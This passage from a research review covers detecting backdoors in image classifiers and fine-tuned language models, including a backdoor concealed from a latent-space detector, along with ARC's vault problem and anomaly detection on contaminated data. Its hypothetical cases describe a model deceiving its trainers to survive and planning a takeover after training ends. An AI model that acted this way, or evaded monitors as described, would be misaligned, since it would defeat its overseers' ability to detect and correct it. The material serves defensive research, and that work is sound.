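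Even a small overlap can matter, because the formula gives flat directions the most weight. Let β = γ = 1, and suppose a sharp direction has a curvature of 99 and a flat direction has a curvature of 0. Their weights in the sum are 0.01 and 1. A trusted example with slopes (1, 0.1) and a triggered input with slopes (0.1, 1) have a correlation of 0.71, although their slopes are nearly perpendicular. Averaging over trusted examples can solve this. If half of them have slopes (1, −0.1) instead, the triggered input's average correlation falls to about 0.01, while that of a clean input with slopes (1, 0.1) is 0.50.

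The Gaussian approximation requires the trusted loss to have a minimum at w\* and to curve in every direction, which isn't true of neural networks. Keenan and colleagues therefore present the argument as geometric intuition. They checked it on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, where 90% of the squared gradient lay in 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for triggered ones. Their theory predicts successful detection when a measure of separation exceeds 1, and here it was 1.15, a narrow margin.

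By the same argument, the score may also raise false alarms. The curvatures describe the loss on trusted examples, so any skill those examples don't use can lie in flat directions, whether it serves a backdoor or a harmless task. In tests with CIFAR-10 as normal data, a variant of the score distinguished CIFAR-10 images from those in other datasets with an AUROC of 0.865 for datasets similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.904 for very different ones. This is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but an operator who considers them harmless would get false alarms.

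### Backdoors in image classifiers

The main image experiments used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. They covered seven attacks on four datasets, in 25 combinations, with triggers in 5% of the training images. The measure was the defence effectiveness rating:

(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 4% but loses 10 percentage points of clean accuracy scores 0.93. The table compares attribution with two of the strongest existing defences. STRIP perturbs each image and measures how uncertain the predictions become, while ANP removes suspicious neurons from the model. The "best class" versions average the scores within each class of trusted images and take the highest average.

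| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| ANP | 0.931 | 0.758 | 0.896 | 0.593 | 0.800 |
| Attribution, average over all | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.890 |
| Attribution, best class, correlation | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.831 | 0.910 |
| Attribution, best class, concordance | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 |

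The best version of attribution scores 0.93, and the next best method scores 0.83. An offline version that also compares test inputs with each other reaches 0.972, but nearly half of its test images contained the trigger, which made them easy to group.

These ratings are optimistic for practical use because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, which requires knowing which images contain triggers. STRIP had the same advantage, so the comparison with it is still fair. With triggers in only 0.1% of training images, the best online version scored 0.63 and the best existing defence scored 0.59.

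A detector can also get a high rating by rejecting every image assigned to the attack's target class. All the attacks make the classifier choose the same class, which is "aeroplane" in CIFAR-10. If an attack always succeeds, rejecting every image classified as an aeroplane scores about 0.95, and rejecting the target class scores above 0.99 on datasets with 100 or more classes. A high rating therefore doesn't prove that a detector can tell a real aeroplane from a triggered image classified as one. A plot for one CIFAR-10 model gives more direct evidence, because the loss correlations separated those two groups.

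### Language models with and without concealment

The language-model experiments include a direct comparison with latent-space detectors. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed hostile reply whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. In a more complex version for Gemma, every prompt began with a short biography, and the trigger was a biography of a software engineer. A third Gemma model used the simple tag, but its backdoor was concealed from a Mahalanobis detector.

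The table gives AUROCs. Mahalanobis++ normalises the activations first, TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and the autoencoder is variational with 32 latent dimensions. The numbers in the first column are counts of fine-tuning examples.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag, 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
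| Gemma, tag, 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag, 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Llama, tag, 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, biography, 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, concealed tag, 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Attribution achieves a score of at least 0.98 throughout. Although the backdoor was concealed only from a Mahalanobis detector, the autoencoder's score fell the most, from 0.956 to 0.365. TED still reached 0.910, so concealment from one latent-space detector does not work equally well against all of them.

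The biography result is more worrying for latent-space methods, because nobody designed that backdoor to evade them. The many other differences between prompts probably obscured the relevant one, as on some of the quirky datasets.

Attribution may have had an easier task than the results in the table make it look, because it measures the loss on the model's own reply. Every successful trigger produced the same hostile sentence, while clean prompts produced varied answers, so a simple text search would have separated them perfectly. Keenan and colleagues also got an AUROC of 1.0 with the offline version on a quirky addition model, where both names produce only "true" or "false", but Mahalanobis distance can match that score. They did not test a model trained to evade detection by the attribution score itself.

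### Computing cost

On one H100 graphics processor, attribution took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, with 1,000 weight draws. The latent-space detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. For images, attribution took 0.12 seconds with 2,000 draws and roughly 0.015 seconds with 250. In the one case tested, 250 draws were enough for a stable result. STRIP took 0.003 seconds.

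Running attribution on a million prompts, at 12 seconds each, would take one processor 139 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a latent-space detector that takes little compute, then using attribution only on the prompts it flags. If the detector flagged 1% of prompts, attribution would take about 33 hours. But attribution would not be run on any backdoor the detector missed, so the combination would lose much of attribution's advantage on concealed backdoors.

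### What the trusted set must contain

Attribution can work when the trusted examples form several groups. A clean photograph of an aeroplane may correlate strongly with trusted aeroplanes and hardly at all with trusted cats. If its correlation is 0.5 with its own class and 0 with the others, the average is 0.05 over ten equally sized classes and 0.005 over 100. Averaging within each class and taking the highest average keeps the score at 0.5. This resembles measuring distance to the nearest of several centres, except that there is no detector to train.

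The best-class versions did better than a plain average on three of the four image datasets, but worse on traffic signs. Taking a maximum gives an anomaly more chances to match something by luck, especially when each class has few trusted examples. The language models had no classes, so their scores were plain averages. Their trusted and clean test prompts came from the same source, so the results don't show how the method handles unfamiliar but harmless requests.

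The reference set can be small. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, the best-class correlation score reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. However, the method also needs trusted examples to guide the weight changes, and the main experiments used another 2,500 images for this on CIFAR-10 and 4,096 prompts for the language models.

Hidden anomalies in the trusted set weaken detection most when they share the mechanism the detector is meant to find. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the plain average and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the best-class correlation. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

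The best-class score probably worsened more because the model labels every triggered image "aeroplane". With 5% contamination, the 2,500 trusted images include 125 triggered images and about 240 genuine aeroplanes. If the method groups images by the model's labels, about a third of its trusted aeroplanes would be triggered images.

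## The diamond and the cameras: who certifies the normal examples

Keenan and colleagues could measure the harm done by triggered images in a trusted set because they had put the images there themselves. An operator has no list of such images, and may not even know what a hidden anomaly would look like. In ARC's example of this difficulty, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour, and an operator uses the predictions to choose a plan for protecting a diamond. A plan is good only if the diamond will actually be in the vault, not just appear on camera.

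### What the trusted set has to contain

ARC assumes a set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does. A good fake would produce the same camera images, so someone has to go in and examine the diamond to certify these examples. They also have to examine the cameras, because a robber might put a screen in front of the lens and then fail to reach the diamond. The diamond would still be there, but a detector trained on that case would learn to treat screens as normal.

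If each inspection takes an hour, 10,000 trusted examples take one person more than five years of full-time work. Situations that leave little room for doubt, such as a locked vault with nobody near it, are quicker to inspect, but relying on them fills the trusted set with easy cases.

Even thorough inspections leave some doubt about rare tampering. After n random inspections without finding any, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 at that confidence takes about 3,000 inspections, and one in a million takes about three million.

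ARC's proposal allows for this with a threshold ε, set above the probability of tampering in the trusted set. In the simplest version, the diamond appears safe for several separate reasons, each responsible for some share of the trusted cases. Any reason with a share of at most ε might be tampering, so the detector flags new cases that depend on it. If ε is 0.1%, the detector accepts new cases that depend on a reason behind 0.5% of the trusted cases and flags those that depend on a reason behind 0.05%, even if that reason doesn't involve tampering.

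This rule can raise many false alarms. If the diamond appears safe for 1,000 equally common, innocent reasons, each accounts for exactly ε of the cases, and the detector flags everything. ARC gives the same example with a billion reasons and suggests making ε smaller. But a smaller ε is safe only if tampering is even rarer than that, and showing that tampering is so rare takes more inspections.

### When checking can cover the cases that matter

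Erik Jenner distinguishes two situations. In the first, people can determine what happened in any case that matters, given enough effort. The trusted set can then cover nearly all the inputs the model will ordinarily receive, and the detector can flag anything outside it. In the second, people can check only easy cases, but the detector must also work on hard ones.

Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, made a similar distinction in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. In the first situation, Xu assumes a clean trusted set of, say, a million examples from the same distribution as future inputs. A detector that flags every mechanism missing from the set should have a false-alarm rate of roughly one in a million, because a more common mechanism would probably have appeared in the set. Collecting more examples lowers the rate.

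That estimate holds for one rare mechanism but not for many. Suppose 10,000 legitimate mechanisms each occur once in a million inputs. About 37% of them will be missing from the trusted set, and together these will cause about 3,700 false alarms per million inputs. An operator who could tell mechanisms apart could at least predict the false-alarm rate, because the share of trusted examples whose mechanism appears only once is a good estimate of it.

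Filan objected that the world keeps producing new events. His example was an AI journalist that has to report on a brief coup attempt in Russia, unlike anything in its first million stories. Xu replied that a new event needn't involve a new mechanism. A model that has learned to add can use the same algorithm to add larger numbers than it has ever seen, and a detector shouldn't flag that. This answer is reasonable for a detector that can recognise an algorithm, but one that measures distances between activations may still flag the larger numbers if they move the activations far enough.

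False alarms are also less damaging here than in Jenner's second situation, because someone can always investigate a flagged case properly, even if 3,700 one-hour inspections are a lot of work.

### From easy cases to hard ones

ARC describes three ways for the diamond to appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, someone tries and a clever defence stops them, or someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, the second case is as new as the third, and a detector may flag a clever defence as readily as a screen in front of the camera. Filan gave the example of a devil who will leave the diamond alone only if the AI beats him at chess. Xu agreed that winning the game would probably count as a new mechanism.

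Packing the trusted examples into a smaller latent region does little about this. Suppose an encoder produces two latent numbers, one for how elaborate the defence is and one for signs of tampering, each measured in units of its spread in the trusted set. An honest but elaborate defence lands at (6, 0), and a simple case with a screen at (0, 3). Their distances from the centre are 6 and 3, so any threshold low enough to catch the tampering also flags the honest defence. Shrinking the latent space by a factor of ten divides both distances by ten, which leaves their order the same.

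Deep SVDD might do somewhat better if the certified defences vary in complexity, because it could then learn to ignore complexity, and this might carry over to more elaborate defences. A shrink autoencoder is less able to do this because its decoder may need information about complexity. But neither loss trains the encoder to respond to tampering, which never occurs in the trusted set. Results from the quirky models show that moving from easy to hard questions can reverse a detector's ranking.

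ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In Xu's illustration, the diamond is present half the time. If the two sensors were independent, both would report a diamond 25% of the time, but both do so about 50% of the time because the same diamond sets off both. The aim is to check whether the sensors agree for their usual reason, without asking how the diamond came to be safe.

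Suppose that when the diamond is absent, each sensor misfires independently 1% of the time. Both then misfire in 0.01% of those cases, so an explanation that has to account for 99.9% of the agreement must include the diamond but can omit double misfires. If a robber makes both sensors misfire, the agreement depends on something the explanation omits, and the detector flags it. The detector doesn't flag a clever defence of the diamond, because the sensors still agree because the diamond is there.

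A replica with the right look and weight would be harder to catch because, like the real diamond, it would set off both sensors through a single object. ARC notes that the real world offers many more relationships than two sensors do, but it has mostly put the idea aside until it has a better account of what an explanation is. A latent-space detector can't use the idea in this form because it has a region and a distance but no list of causes from which to remove one.

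### Hidden aims in the trusted set

Inspectors can confirm that a prediction was right but may not be able to tell why the model made it. In another of ARC's examples, a model trained to predict videos comes to pursue a different goal, making paperclips. It predicts accurately during training because it concludes that it has to in order to survive. Once deployed, it gives deliberately wrong answers that help it make more paperclips. Every training example passes inspection even though the model was pursuing its own goal in all of them, so a one-class detector trained on those examples treats reasoning toward that goal as normal.

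ARC replies that the betrayal would still involve a new mechanism, even if it used the same parts of the model. During training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. During the betrayal, that decision changes, or the answers start to vary for strategic reasons.

Filan pressed Xu on a case in which a model plans each day to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and checks the date before acting. Training stops at day 40. Xu answered that any explanation of the model's good behaviour must include the fact that this check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies. Noticing this doesn't require knowing what the model will do next.

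Mahalanobis distance could detect such a change if the check shows up in the activations. Suppose one of 4,096 independent coordinates records the check's result and has a standard deviation of 0.01 on trusted data, while the others have a standard deviation of 1. A shift of 1 in that coordinate is 100 standard deviations, which adds 10,000 to a squared distance that usually varies by about 91. A compressed latent space is less suitable because the encoder may drop that coordinate. An autoencoder doesn't need to encode a number that barely changes on trusted data, since the decoder can supply it as a constant.

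The same sensitivity causes false alarms. Xu concedes that a detector that flags every changed constant would also flag the year 2024 if all the training data predated it. ARC thinks it may be acceptable for this problem to flag unfamiliar situations and then oversee them more closely, unlike in the vault, where the detector has to accept new defences.

The reply is weaker if the model has no fixed decision to be honest, but instead compares the benefits of honesty and deception every time and chooses whichever is greater. Suppose the advantage of honesty averages 6 on the trusted set, with a standard deviation of 2, and falls to −1 on the day of the betrayal. That is 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, but in 4,096 dimensions it adds only about 11 to the squared distance, far too little to notice. It is also debatable whether this is a new mechanism, because the model made the same comparison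 as always and got a different result. Filan similarly argued that, at a high enough level of description, a model that is always waiting for its chance reasons the same way before and after the chance comes.

So ARC's reply is plausible for a mechanism that was never active in training, which is roughly what a backdoor is, but much less convincing for a calculation that ran throughout training and happened to favour honesty. Even when the method works, it raises the alarm only as the model starts to deceive. ARC would then shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case, but acknowledges that this may not be enough if even a brief shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can judge the flagged case correctly.

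### Attacks hidden in normal traffic

Ordinary contamination is easier to study, because researchers can add known attacks to normal data and measure the effect. For Mahalanobis distance, part of the effect follows from the formula. If a fraction η of the training examples forms one tight cluster of anomalies, the distance from the mean to the cluster's centre can't exceed

√((1 − η)/η),

however far away the cluster lies. The limit is about 10 when η is 1% and only 3 when η is 10%, because the anomalies themselves inflate the spread. If the 10% consists of ten equal clusters in perpendicular directions, the limit for each is about 10 again. The kind of contamination can therefore matter as much as the amount, and the experiments in *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* also suggest that its effect depends on the structure of the anomalies as well as their share.

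The shrink autoencoder's target, the origin, stays fixed when attacks enter the training data, but the penalty pulls the hidden attacks towards it along with the normal examples. Nguyễn, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Robust anomaly detection methods for contamination network data*, tested the effect on four of the CTU-13 botnet recordings by adding different types and proportions of attacks to the normal data. The shrink autoencoder's latent vectors often gave better detection than those from a denoising autoencoder or principal component analysis, and they were less sensitive to contamination. This favours the shrink regulariser, though a method can be less sensitive than those two and still lose a good deal of accuracy. In *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024), which covers six unsupervised deep-learning methods, hidden attacks in the training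 data made detection significantly worse.

### Training on data nobody has labelled

Some methods try to work out which training examples are anomalies. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, proposed one that alternates between guessing the labels and training the detector. ("Latent" here refers to the unknown labels.) Applied to Deep SVDD, it uses two losses:

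- ‖φ(x) − c‖² for examples it currently labels normal, which pulls them towards the centre;
- 1/‖φ(x) − c‖² for examples it currently labels anomalous, which pushes them away.

At each step, the method ranks a batch of examples by the first loss minus the second and labels the top fraction α as anomalies. It then updates the network and repeats the process. A softer version gives the suspected anomalies an equal mix of both losses, in case some labels are wrong. At test time, the anomaly score is the first loss alone.

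The operator has to supply α. With α = 0.1, the method labels ten examples in every batch of 100 as anomalies, even if the batch contains none. Moderate errors in α did little harm on CIFAR-10, where the hard version lost at most 1.4 percentage points of AUROC when α was off by five percentage points.

With 10% contamination on CIFAR-10, a strong existing detector scored 0.913 when trained as if its data were clean, 0.935 when it filtered out suspected anomalies, and 0.949 with the new method. Clean data would have given about 0.957. The tests favoured the new method in one respect: the hidden anomalies came from the same nine classes as the test anomalies, so pushing them away trained the detector on the kinds of anomaly it would have to find.

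A harder test used surveillance video of a pedestrian walkway, with up to 30% contamination. The table gives AUROCs.

| Training method | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all data as normal | 0.852 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Filter out suspected anomalies | 0.827 | 0.749 | 0.693 |
| Guess labels, hard version | 0.823 | 0.596 | 0.568 |
| Guess labels, soft version | 0.868 | 0.792 | 0.715 |

The soft version did best throughout, but it too lost 0.153 as contamination rose from 10% to 30%. The hard version did worse than ignoring the contamination at all three levels. Once it labels an ordinary frame as an anomaly, training pushes that frame away from the normal data, which can make the mistake look correct at the next step. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) still treats the method as the state of the art for contaminated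 data.

*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for α. Its method trains an autoencoder for only ten passes through the data and records the cosine similarity between each example and its reconstruction after every pass. An example's score is the standard deviation of the changes in similarity from one pass to the next. A steady rise from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 gives a score of zero, while similarities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.85 give about 0.15. An isolation forest then picks out the unusual scores, and the method deletes those examples before any detector trains on the data.

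Cleaning raised F₁, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are real, by an average of 11.2% across eight detectors. It kept at least 90% of the normal examples and, in the best cases, removed all the contamination. But it relies on anomalies being rare enough for their scores to lie in sparsely populated regions, and it became ineffective when contamination was high. It also deletes some examples from data that was already clean.

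A third approach leaves the training data alone and corrects the detector's output. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, add outside evidence T(x) to a contaminated detector's normality score s(x):

s′(x) = s(x) + T(x)/β.

The constant β controls how much the evidence counts. Suppose a contaminated detector scores a normal input −1 and an anomaly −0.8, which is the wrong order. If the evidence is 2 for the normal input and 0 for the anomaly, then β = 5 changes the scores to −0.6 and −0.8, which corrects the order. The evidence can come from a pretrained image model, the local outlier factor or an expert's knowledge.

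This needs neither α nor the training data, and the formula sets no limit on how common anomalies can be. However, normal inputs must score sufficiently higher on the evidence than the contaminated mixture as a whole. If the evidence comes from the local outlier factor, rarity matters again, because a large cluster of similar anomalies is dense and therefore looks normal. In the vault, the evidence would have to distinguish a real diamond from a convincing fake. An operator with such evidence could have used it to certify the trusted set.

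Another option is to label a few anomalies. Wu et al. (2022), in *Understanding and Mitigating Data Contamination in Deep Anomaly Detection*, train on contaminated data together with a small set of labelled anomalies, which they consider much more affordable than building a completely clean training set. The owner of the vault could stage some tampering and label it. But as Patra and Ben Taieb point out, labelled anomalies help less when real ones differ from them, and a robber may well use a method the owner didn't think of.

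In much ordinary data, it is reasonable to assume that anomalies are rare. Patra and Ben Taieb note that studies of contamination usually consider levels of up to 20%, and that the median share of anomalies in a collection of 57 image and text datasets is 5%. The assumption suits the vault less well. The rarest examples in a trusted set may be the elaborate honest defences that took the most work to certify, and a cleaning method could delete those first. A hidden aim that affects every training example isn't rare, so no method that looks for a suspicious minority will find it.
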